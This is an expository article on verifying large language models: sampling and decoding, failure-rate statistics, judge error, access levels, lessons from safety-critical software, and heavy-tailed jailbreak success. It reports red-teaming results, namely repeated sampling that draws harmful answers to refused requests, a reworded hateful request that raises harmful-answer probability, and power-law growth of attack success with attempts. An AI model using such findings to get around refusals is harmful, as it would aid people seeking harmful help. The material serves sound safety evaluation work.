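# Verifying Large Language Models: Rare Behaviour, Black-Box Access and the Cost of Training

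## What are rare behaviour, black-box access and verification?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, usually trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then offers it as a chatbot, a programming assistant or part of other software. Verifying such a model means showing that its behaviour has some stated property, for instance that it gives out instructions for a weapon in fewer than one conversation in a million. An ordinary test will usually miss a failure that rare. Many people who want to check a model have only black-box access, meaning they can send it inputs and read its outputs. Finding out why the model fails may require training more models, which few people can afford.

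### One prompt, many answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer *x* to a prompt *c* is therefore a product of many small steps:

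p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

Each prompt thus has a whole distribution of possible answers, and a user who asks once sees a single draw from it.

A setting controls how the software picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same answer. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a number called the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, with a refusal (probability 0.99) or with a word that leads into a harmful reply (0.01). Greedy decoding never produces the harmful opening. Random sampling produces it about once in a hundred answers at temperature 1, once in ten thousand at 0.5 and once in eleven at 2.

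Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that practitioners rarely use greedy decoding, and that providers of commercial interfaces generally don't state which decoding method they use. Testing with greedy decoding therefore misses rare answers that ordinary users can get.

A test that takes one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions a safe model should refuse, without any jailbreak (a wording designed to defeat the refusal). Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request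 at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%, and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B under greedy decoding, but its rate was ten percentage points lower with repeated sampling, so the single-answer test also missed a difference between the two models. All five are fairly small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, so the percentages should not be applied to the largest current systems.

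### What goes into a failure rate

The claim that a model fails once in a million uses has a definite meaning only once we specify a distribution of prompts, the model and its sampling settings, and a judge. The judge is the classifier, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as a failure.

For a single prompt *c*, let *h(x, c)* equal 1 if the judge counts answer *x* as a failure and 0 if not. The probability that one randomly sampled answer fails is then

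Q(c) = Σₓ p(x | c) · h(x, c),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Angell and colleagues use the name query-risk for this quantity; a more general name, which also fits behaviour that is not harmful, is the elicitation probability. The failure rate over a prompt distribution *D* is its average:

R = Σ_c D(c) · Q(c).

Changing any ingredient changes *R*, sometimes by a lot. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, while Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. So a rate measured on StrongREJECT doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, and even a reassuring rate in ordinary use is little evidence of how the model responds to people who are trying to do harm.

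The measured rate depends just as much on the judge. The StrongREJECT judge gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), they had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and counted answers that scored at least 50 on both. Both cut-offs are reasonable, but other reasonable cut-offs would give different rates.

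Judges also make mistakes, and these matter more when the behaviour being measured is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with 10,000 harmless answers still has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that judges of this kind are fallible. Some of the jump from 1.6% to 74.0% could in principle come from the judge's mistakes, though we can't tell how much from the figures alone.

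### Rare across prompts, across answers, or in severity

The tail of a model's behaviour is what it does in the rare cases far from its typical output. Two models can have the same failure rate but quite different tails. For example, model A might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on any other, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given prompt. Both have a failure rate of one in a million.

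Suppose a tester chooses 1,000 prompts at random and asks each one 10,000 times, giving ten million answers. Model B should show about ten failures. Model A will almost certainly show none, because the chance that the 1,000 prompts include a bad one is only about 0.1%. If the tester instead drew ten million prompts separately and asked each once, the expected number of failures would be ten for either model. The difference also matters after release, because a user who comes across one of model A's bad prompts can reproduce the failure at will and pass the prompt on.

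Real models seem to mix the two patterns. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, without trying to make them adversarial. For one request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For the worst of the 25 paraphrases, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 0.19. Anyone could check the higher estimate by asking a few dozen times. The lower one depends on a statistical method that reweights samples from an altered model, and the researchers' reference runs of 10,000 answers are too short to confirm it. Even if the lower estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the probabilities for the two wordings still differ more than a thousandfold.

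A yes-or-no judge records whether an answer is a failure, but not how severe it is. An answer that scores 0.75 and one that scores 1 each add one to the count, and the scale stops at 1 even for an answer that helps someone kill a thousand people. Losing this information may be tolerable where harms are all of similar size. It is much less tolerable if harms are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that larger harms become rarer so slowly that a few extreme ones can dominate the total. A developer could then halve the number of failures and leave the expected damage almost unchanged.

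### Rare events at the scale of deployment

At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion prompts a day produce

10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000

failures a day on average.

The expected number of failures is different from the chance of seeing at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day with a failure rate of one in a million. The expected number of failures is then one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of days would have none. At a billion queries a day the distinction stops mattering, because practically every day would have failures.

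A billion messages a day is a conservative figure for the most popular service. *"Make a PPT" to "Recommend a Restaurant"* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) reported, citing a usage study by Chatterji and his co-authors, that ChatGPT received an average of 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. If one message in a million led to a failure, there would be about 2,600 failures a day, or about one every half minute.

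The count is now more than a year old and almost certainly too low. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* put weekly users at over 700 million by July 2025, and NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?* (2026) gives a reported 1.2 billion. If the number of messages per user has held steady, a rough extrapolation would put the daily total at around 4.5 billion now.

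Multiplying the failure rate by the daily total is valid only if both refer to the same prompts and the same model. Multiplying a rate measured on harmful requests by the total number of messages would greatly overstate the number of failures. A service may also run several models at once, each with its own failure rate.

### Verification and the search for failures

Much safety testing is a search for examples of failure. The best-known form is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A single success proves that the system can produce the behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues observe that a closed model, which accepts and returns text through a procedure hidden from the user, is sufficient for this kind of existence proof. They consider it sufficient only in principle for evaluating how a model behaves in general, because the provider may change the system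 between tests.

Verifying a model means making a claim about its behaviour on inputs that the testers did not try. The strongest such claim is that no input produces a given failure. Testing alone cannot establish this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of twenty tokens, and real prompts are often far longer. A mathematical proof about the network's computation could in principle cover every prompt at once.

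The statistical form is weaker because it allows for failures. It puts an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts drawn from a stated distribution, at a confidence level such as 95%.

Searching for failures and bounding their rate require different ways of choosing prompts. Red-teamers pick prompts they expect to make the model fail, which suits a search. But the fraction of their attempts that succeed does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. If they find no failures, that does not show how many remain, because they may only have lacked time or imagination.

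### Levels of access

An analyst's options depend on how much access the developer gives. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish the levels of access in the table below. In the table, weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine what the model computes. A gradient shows how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.

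| Access | What the analyst receives | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the analyst sends | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need no gradients |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as token probabilities | Also attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The means to run any procedure on the model indirectly, without copying its weights | Also gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
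| White-box | Weights, activations (the network's intermediate values) and gradients | All of the above, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Scrutiny of data and methods, better-aimed tests |

Even grey-box access is much more useful than black-box access. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a user would want to know how confident the model is in its first suggestion. Most methods of estimating that confidence use the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, which a black-box user can't see. That user can ask the chatbot for a percentage, but the answer is not guaranteed to match the probability inside the model.

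Outside-the-box access is separate from the scale that ranks the other kinds of access. An auditor could have every document about a model's training and still be unable to send the model a prompt. The reverse is common. A developer who releases an open-weight model, which anybody can download, gives everyone white-box access but may keep the training data and code private. A fully open model also comes with the data, the training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

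Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can still learn a good deal from queries, but their answer to "is this model safe?" will depend on which row of the table describes their access.

### Withheld access and opacity

Developers can obstruct verification by withholding a model's weights, but a contract or a law could remove that obstacle. The model would still be opaque, because even the owner of the weights cannot work out its behaviour by inspecting them.

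The formula for *Q(c)* shows why. Anyone with the weights can calculate the probability of a particular answer to many decimal places. But the failure probability is a sum over every answer the judge would count, and with the same vocabulary there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Nobody can add up that many, so the owner has to sample, much as an outsider does. Angell and colleagues had full access to their five models and still drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, over three million per model, to get reference figures. Their own method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples but still gives an estimate. Explaining a behaviour can require more access than measuring it. Michaelov and colleagues say that open weights are only sometimes enough for research into a model's internal mechanisms, which may also require the training data or code.

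Rare behaviour, restricted access and the cost of training make one another harder to deal with. The method of Angell and colleagues needs fewer samples because it alters the model's activations to make failures common, then corrects for the alteration, but this requires access to the weights. They suggest that a version might work with output probabilities and the ability to write the opening of the model's answer, but leave this to future work. An outsider with only black-box access can't use the method, and would need millions of queries to see even a handful of failures that occur once in a million. If the outsider then suspects that a particular part of the training data caused the failures, the direct test is to train one model with that data and another without it, which requires access to the data and the money for both runs. The tester then has to measure a one-in-a-million rate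 in each model precisely enough to tell the two apart.

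## How many tests does it take to bound a rare failure?

Suppose a tester draws *n* prompts at random from a stated prompt distribution, takes one answer to each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, a clean run like this has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left standing is the 95% upper limit:

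(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95% describes the method, meaning that a tester who uses it repeatedly will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
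| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

These numbers hold only if no test fails. A single failure in 3 million tests raises the 95% limit to about 1.6 in a million. Even a model with a true failure rate of one in two million, half the rate the tester wants to rule out, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure.

Testers who try several candidates and report the best one need even more tests, because that candidate may have done well by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a union bound, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and the number of clean tests required doubles.

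To show with 95% confidence that a service would average less than one failure a day, a tester must run as many tests as the service receives messages in three days, and see no failures. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so it would need nearly 8 billion tests. Testing on this scale takes a lot of computing. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) drew a million samples for each of 50 harmful inputs, and the full set of runs took roughly two weeks on eight H800 processors. The paper's 99% confidence applies to each input separately. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 50 bounds hold would be about 60%.

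### Estimating the rate itself

An upper limit may be far above the true rate. To estimate the rate, the tester has to see failures. The Monte Carlo estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, and its typical error relative to the true rate is

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed, which is *np* on average. Ten failures give a relative error of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%. If the failure rate is one in a million, observing a hundred failures takes about 100 million tests. A tester comparing two models needs around 24 million tests of each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of one in a million from a rate of two in a million, at the usual 5% significance level. Some sampling methods need far fewer tests because they make failures artificially common, but they rely on extra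 assumptions.

The standard measure of the uncertainty is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and uses the exact binomial distribution. Suppose a tester finds 10 failures in 10,000 tests. The lower end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which 10 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 10 or fewer would. The interval runs from roughly 0.00048 to 0.0018, a difference of nearly a factor of four.

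The more familiar normal approximation gives about 0.0004 to 0.0016, which is too low at both ends. With no failures, it gives an interval from zero to zero, as if failure were impossible. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare failures, even 10,000 may be too few. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact interval is also awkward, because its lower end stays at zero until a failure appears and the bounds then jump.

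### When the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed that the tester knows which answers are failures. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers, then a million answers will contain about 10 failures, and the judge will catch about 9 of them. It will also flag about 1,000 good answers, so about 99% of the flags will be false and the flag rate will be about a hundred times the true failure rate. The judge would flag about 1 in 1,000 answers even if the model never failed, so running more tests can't bring the flag rate below that.

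A correction exists. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity (the share of failures it catches), *f* its false-positive rate, *r* the flag rate and *θ* the true failure rate. Then

r = sθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (r − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The paper estimates *s* and *f* from a calibration set with known labels and gives a confidence interval for the result.

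With exact values, the formula gives the right answer in the example. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, 0.001009 and 0.001, so a tiny error in *f* ruins the result. Checking the judge on 10,000 good answers would leave an uncertainty in *f* about thirty times larger than *θ*, and the corrected rate could easily come out negative. Estimating *θ* to within 10% would take about a billion good answers labelled by people. Without the judge, people could reach the same precision by labelling about 10 million random answers, assuming they made no mistakes.

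Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work. Among 11 million answers, the judge would flag about 11,000, of which about 100 would be real failures. Checking these removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed, which make up about one in a million of the unflagged answers, so the tester still needs a separate estimate of *s*.

The formula also fails if *s* equals *f*, because the judge's flags then carry no information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly rules out this case, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as *s* and *f* get close.

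*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by customer-transaction agents for which the judge reported a failure rate of 0%, and concludes that nobody can bound the true rate from that figure without independent human data. If the tester knew *s*, the fraction of failures the judge catches, then *n* tests with no flagged failures would give an upper limit of about 3/(*ns*). A judge that catches a fifth of failures would therefore require five times as many tests as a perfect judge to reach the same limit. If *s* could be close to zero, the tests give no useful limit.

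Calibration may not carry over to new material either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those figures to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They assumed that its error rates transfer to pairs of human reviewers, which they call plausible but untested. Three errors in 94 are also compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough for measuring something common, but it is far too wide for a one-in-a-million failure.

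### Related prompts and the wrong population

The 3/*n* rule counts independent tests. Suppose 3 million prompts come from 3,000 templates, each with 1,000 variations of names and places. If all the variations of a template succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run 3,000 tests, and the limit is one in a thousand. Partial dependence does damage too. With *m* prompts per template and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the effective number of tests is roughly

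n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A correlation *ρ* of just 0.01 cuts the effective number of tests from 3 million to about 270,000. The tester also can't estimate *ρ* from a run with no failures, because every outcome is the same.

The limit also applies only to the population that supplied the prompts. If one message in 10,000 comes from somebody seeking harmful help, and one in ten of those attempts works, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who samples only innocent questions could see no failures in a billion tests and still set the limit for the whole service several thousand times too low. Random sampling is also practically useless for finding a failure that only one hidden phrase triggers.

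### The same wall in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so observing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

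Language models are easier to test in some ways, because a tester can run many copies in parallel and a short answer takes seconds. A well-funded group could therefore run three million tests. But popular models handle billions of messages a day, so a guarantee of at most one failure in a million is rather weak.

Developers can also fix each failure they find and project the improvement forward, which engineers call reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as successive bugs were removed. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones are harder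 to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

They add that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can give confidence that it hasn't. This problem seems at least as serious for language models, because further training can change behaviour on prompts unrelated to the failure it was meant to fix.

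Another shortcut is to combine several safeguards. If a model produces a harmful answer once in a thousand requests and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in a thousand, multiplying the two gives one in a million. But multiplying is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. A request worded oddly enough to get past the model's refusal may well get past the filter too. Without independence, the combined rate could be as high as one in a thousand, and confirming that it is lower requires testing the whole system.

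Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. This made doubts about the test oracle more important. The oracle is the part of the set-up that decides whether an output is right, which for a language model is the judge. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

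### Can earlier evidence replace tests?

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor count evidence other than the tests. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. If all rates are equally likely at the start, *n* clean tests again give a 95% limit of about 3/*n*. If earlier evidence is worth *M* clean tests, the limit is about 3/(*n* + *M*). To bring the limit down to one in a million with only a million tests, the assessor needs earlier evidence worth about two million more.

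Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993. If an assessor with no prior knowledge sees a system run for some time without failing, they can give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours, the assessor must have more or less believed it before the test.

A good track record doesn't justify that much confidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, assuming the products are alike. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that the expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates often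 turn out to be wrong.

An assessor might instead have grounds to think that a program contains no faults at all, which would justify a very strong prior. This is plausible for some small programs, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a language model under plain random sampling. Every token then has a nonzero probability, so a harmful answer can be extremely unlikely but never impossible.

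### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, carry the Bayesian approach over to language models. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated pattern of use. Software engineers call that pattern an operational profile. Their method, HIP-LLM, works as follows:

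1. The assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The number of successes *C* in *N* tasks updates the estimated success rate of each subdomain.
2. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so results from one kind of coding inform the estimate for another. Domains remain independent.
3. Weights from the operational profile combine the subdomain rates into a rate for each domain and then for the whole model.
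4. The assessor gives ranges for the numbers that define the prior, instead of single values. The method repeats the calculation across those ranges and reports an envelope of results.

The ranges let an assessor put vague beliefs into the calculation. Somebody who thinks a model's success rate in reasoning is between 0.8 and 0.9, and considers that belief worth 30 to 100 observations, can enter both ranges directly. In a simplified version for rare failures, suppose one expert thinks the earlier evidence is worth nothing and another thinks it is worth two million clean tests. After a million further clean tests, the envelope for the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would run from one in a million to three in a million, depending on which expert is right.

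The researchers tried HIP-LLM on four models, using two coding and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 0.91 on one reading benchmark and 0.55 on the other, so its estimated reliability in reading depended heavily on the weight given to each benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.84, so the weights mattered much less. The researchers based the weights on the sizes of the datasets, which they acknowledge cannot replace data on real use.

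These success rates, from 0.42 to 0.91, are far below those of a system that rarely fails. In simulations where the researchers knew the true answer, HIP-LLM was not clearly more accurate than simpler Bayesian methods. With large samples and the correct usage weights, its central estimates were off by 0.006 to 0.008, about the same as theirs. HIP-LLM's main contribution is to show how much the answer depends on the prior.

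It also assumes that tasks are independent. A task may contain several related prompts, but each task starts in a fresh session and nothing carries over from the last. It therefore excludes long shared contexts and agentic workflows, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools and each step depends on the one before. That is a serious restriction now that so much use of these models is agentic. An agent that misreads a file early on may act on the mistake a hundred times, and those errors would not be independent.

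### Statistical certificates

A statistical certificate is a formal upper limit on the failure rate over a stated distribution of prompts. In *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, the specification is a short program that generates random prompts. One privacy specification builds a context and prompts the model to continue it with an email address. The tester runs the program 50 times and uses the results to bound the probability that the model gives out private data.

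Anybody can read the program and see which prompts such a certificate covers. But the guarantee applies only to the average over that distribution of prompts, so the model may still always fail on some of them. Prompts outside the distribution get no guarantee. The Lumos paper notes that a certificate based on one sampled answer per prompt also holds only for the decoding settings used in the test. The privacy specification can avoid this limitation by using a separate verifier that bounds the probability of a leak over all possible answers to each prompt.

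That removes the uncertainty about which answer the model gives, but the tester still has only 50 prompts. If all 50 produce good answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. Certifying a rate below one in a million with one answer per prompt would still take 3 million tests without a failure.

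## In what sense are the failures of language models heavy-tailed?

"Heavy-tailed failures" can mean that harm is concentrated in a few extremely severe failures, or that some prompts almost never produce a failure while others do so readily. A limit on the failure rate reflects neither, because it counts every failure equally, however severe, and averages over prompts. There is fairly good evidence that prompts vary this widely, but very little that severity is heavy-tailed.

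### What makes a tail heavy

Suppose every failure has a number *X* for its severity. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the standard definition. The distribution of *X* is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If two independent draws from such a distribution have a very large sum, it is probably because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

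This can make an average very misleading. Suppose one use in a thousand causes a $100 loss, one in a million causes a $1 million loss, and the rest cause none. The expected loss is $1.10 per use, and $1 of that comes from the rarer loss. A tester who observes 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of seeing no million-dollar loss, and will then estimate the average at around 10 cents. If one does occur, the estimate jumps to about $10.

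Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such extremes. As *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains, the central limit theorem describes the bulk of a distribution, while extreme value theory describes its tail. One of its main results dates from the 1970s, and *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) credits it to Pickands and to Balkema and de Haan. For a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

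P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here *σ* sets the scale and *ξ*, the tail index, sets the shape. At *ξ* = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive index means a heavy tail, and a negative one means the values have an upper limit, as *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) sets out.

The three tails below all have an average excess of 1 over the threshold.

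| Tail index | Excess above 2 | Excess above 10 | Excess above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 13% | never (the ceiling is 5) | never |
| 0 | 14% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1 in 121 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The tails are nearly indistinguishable at moderate values and differ noticeably only at values that most tests will never reach. They also have the same conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of all values above a chosen quantile (for example, the average of the worst tenth). Conditional value-at-risk measures how bad the tail is on average, not its shape.

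The index also determines how reliable averages are. At 0.5 or above the variance is infinite, and at 1 or above the mean is infinite too. Halving the typical error of a sample mean takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, but about a thousand times as much at an index of 0.9.

To estimate the index, an analyst picks a threshold and fits the formula to the values above it. Beirlant, Joossens and Segers (2009), in *Second-Order Refined Peaks-Over-Threshold Modelling for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, note that the formula typically fits well only at high thresholds, so the analyst can use only a small upper fraction of the data. Raising the threshold makes the estimate noisier, so analysts usually compromise by choosing the lowest threshold above which the estimate changes little.

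### Attempts until the first failure

The best evidence for heavy tails in language models comes from repeated attempts at the same task. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed two datasets. In the first, collected by Brown and colleagues, the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, attempted 128 mathematics problems many times each. In the second, Hughes and colleagues repeatedly tried to jailbreak Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama models with 159 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. "Success" means a correct answer on the mathematics problems and a harmful answer on HarmBench, so a successful attack is a failure of the model.

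If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. Schaeffer and colleagues checked each problem and prompt separately and found the exponential decline they expected.

The averages behaved differently. Across a whole benchmark, for most models,

−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ A · k^(−β),

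which is a power law. Once most problems have been solved, the left side is nearly equal to the share still unsolved. The exponent *β* ranged from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. For attacks with text prompts it ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini.

Because these exponents are small, the attack success rate rises slowly with more attempts. In the later stages, halving the share of unbroken prompts takes about four times as many attempts at *β* = 0.49 and about fifteen times as many at *β* = 0.26. For GPT-4o, the fitted curve gives an average attack success rate of about 55% after 100 attempts, 79% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000.

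### How exponentials add up to a power law

The explanation lies in how *q* varies between problems. Suppose it follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to q^(a−1)(1 − q)^(b−1). Averaging (1 − *q*)^*k* over that distribution gives the share still unsolved after *k* attempts:

S(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)^k · q^(a−1)(1 − q)^(b−1) dq / B(a, b) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

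B(*a*, *b*) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Multiplying by (1 − *q*)^*k* only adds *k* to the second exponent, so the integral is another constant of the same kind. In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to non-integers,

S(k) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · k^(−a)

for large *k*. The exponent depends only on *a*, which governs how thickly the problems crowd towards *q* = 0. The other parameter changes only the constant in front.

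If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the average single-attempt success probability is one third, and 8.8% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts. If every problem had a success probability of exactly one third, the unsolved share would be (2/3)^100, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The difference comes from the hardest problems. Under this distribution, the chance that *q* is below *x* is √*x*, so a tenth of all problems have a success probability below 1%. These make up more than four-fifths of the problems still unsolved after 100 attempts.

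The same calculation shows that a run of failed attacks proves little. Under this distribution, a prompt that has survived 100 attempts has about a 71% chance of surviving 100 more. If all values of *q* are equally likely (*a* = *b* = 1), the chance is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same even odds for an assessor who knows only that a system has run without failure.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *β* if and only if the density of *q* near zero behaves like q^(β−1). The real data fitted a rescaled Kumaraswamy distribution, which is a relative of the Beta distribution. The researchers had to rescale it because the highest single-attempt success probability was often only about 0.01 or 0.1.

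This pattern is heavy-tailed in the sense defined earlier. *S*(*k*) is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt needs more than *k* attempts, so a power law in *S*(*k*) means that the number of attempts until the first success has a heavy tail. The tail index is 1/*β*, which is about 2 to 4 for the text attacks, so the average number of attempts needed would be infinite if the power law continued forever.

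The extreme cases in this tail are the prompts on which the model is hardest to break. This partly helps the developer, because a smaller *β* means an attacker needs more attempts to break the last few prompts. It also makes the model harder to verify, because prompts that look safe after a thousand attempts may include many with failure probabilities of one in ten thousand or one in a million.

### How general is the power law?

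Llama 3 8B was the one exception in the jailbreaking data, as its share of unbroken prompts fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline. The power law therefore depends on the model and on the prompts.

They suggest two reasons why it may show up so often in published work. Benchmark builders deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern than a dull one. Both seem plausible, but neither is a reason to expect the same exponent for the prompts that ordinary users send.

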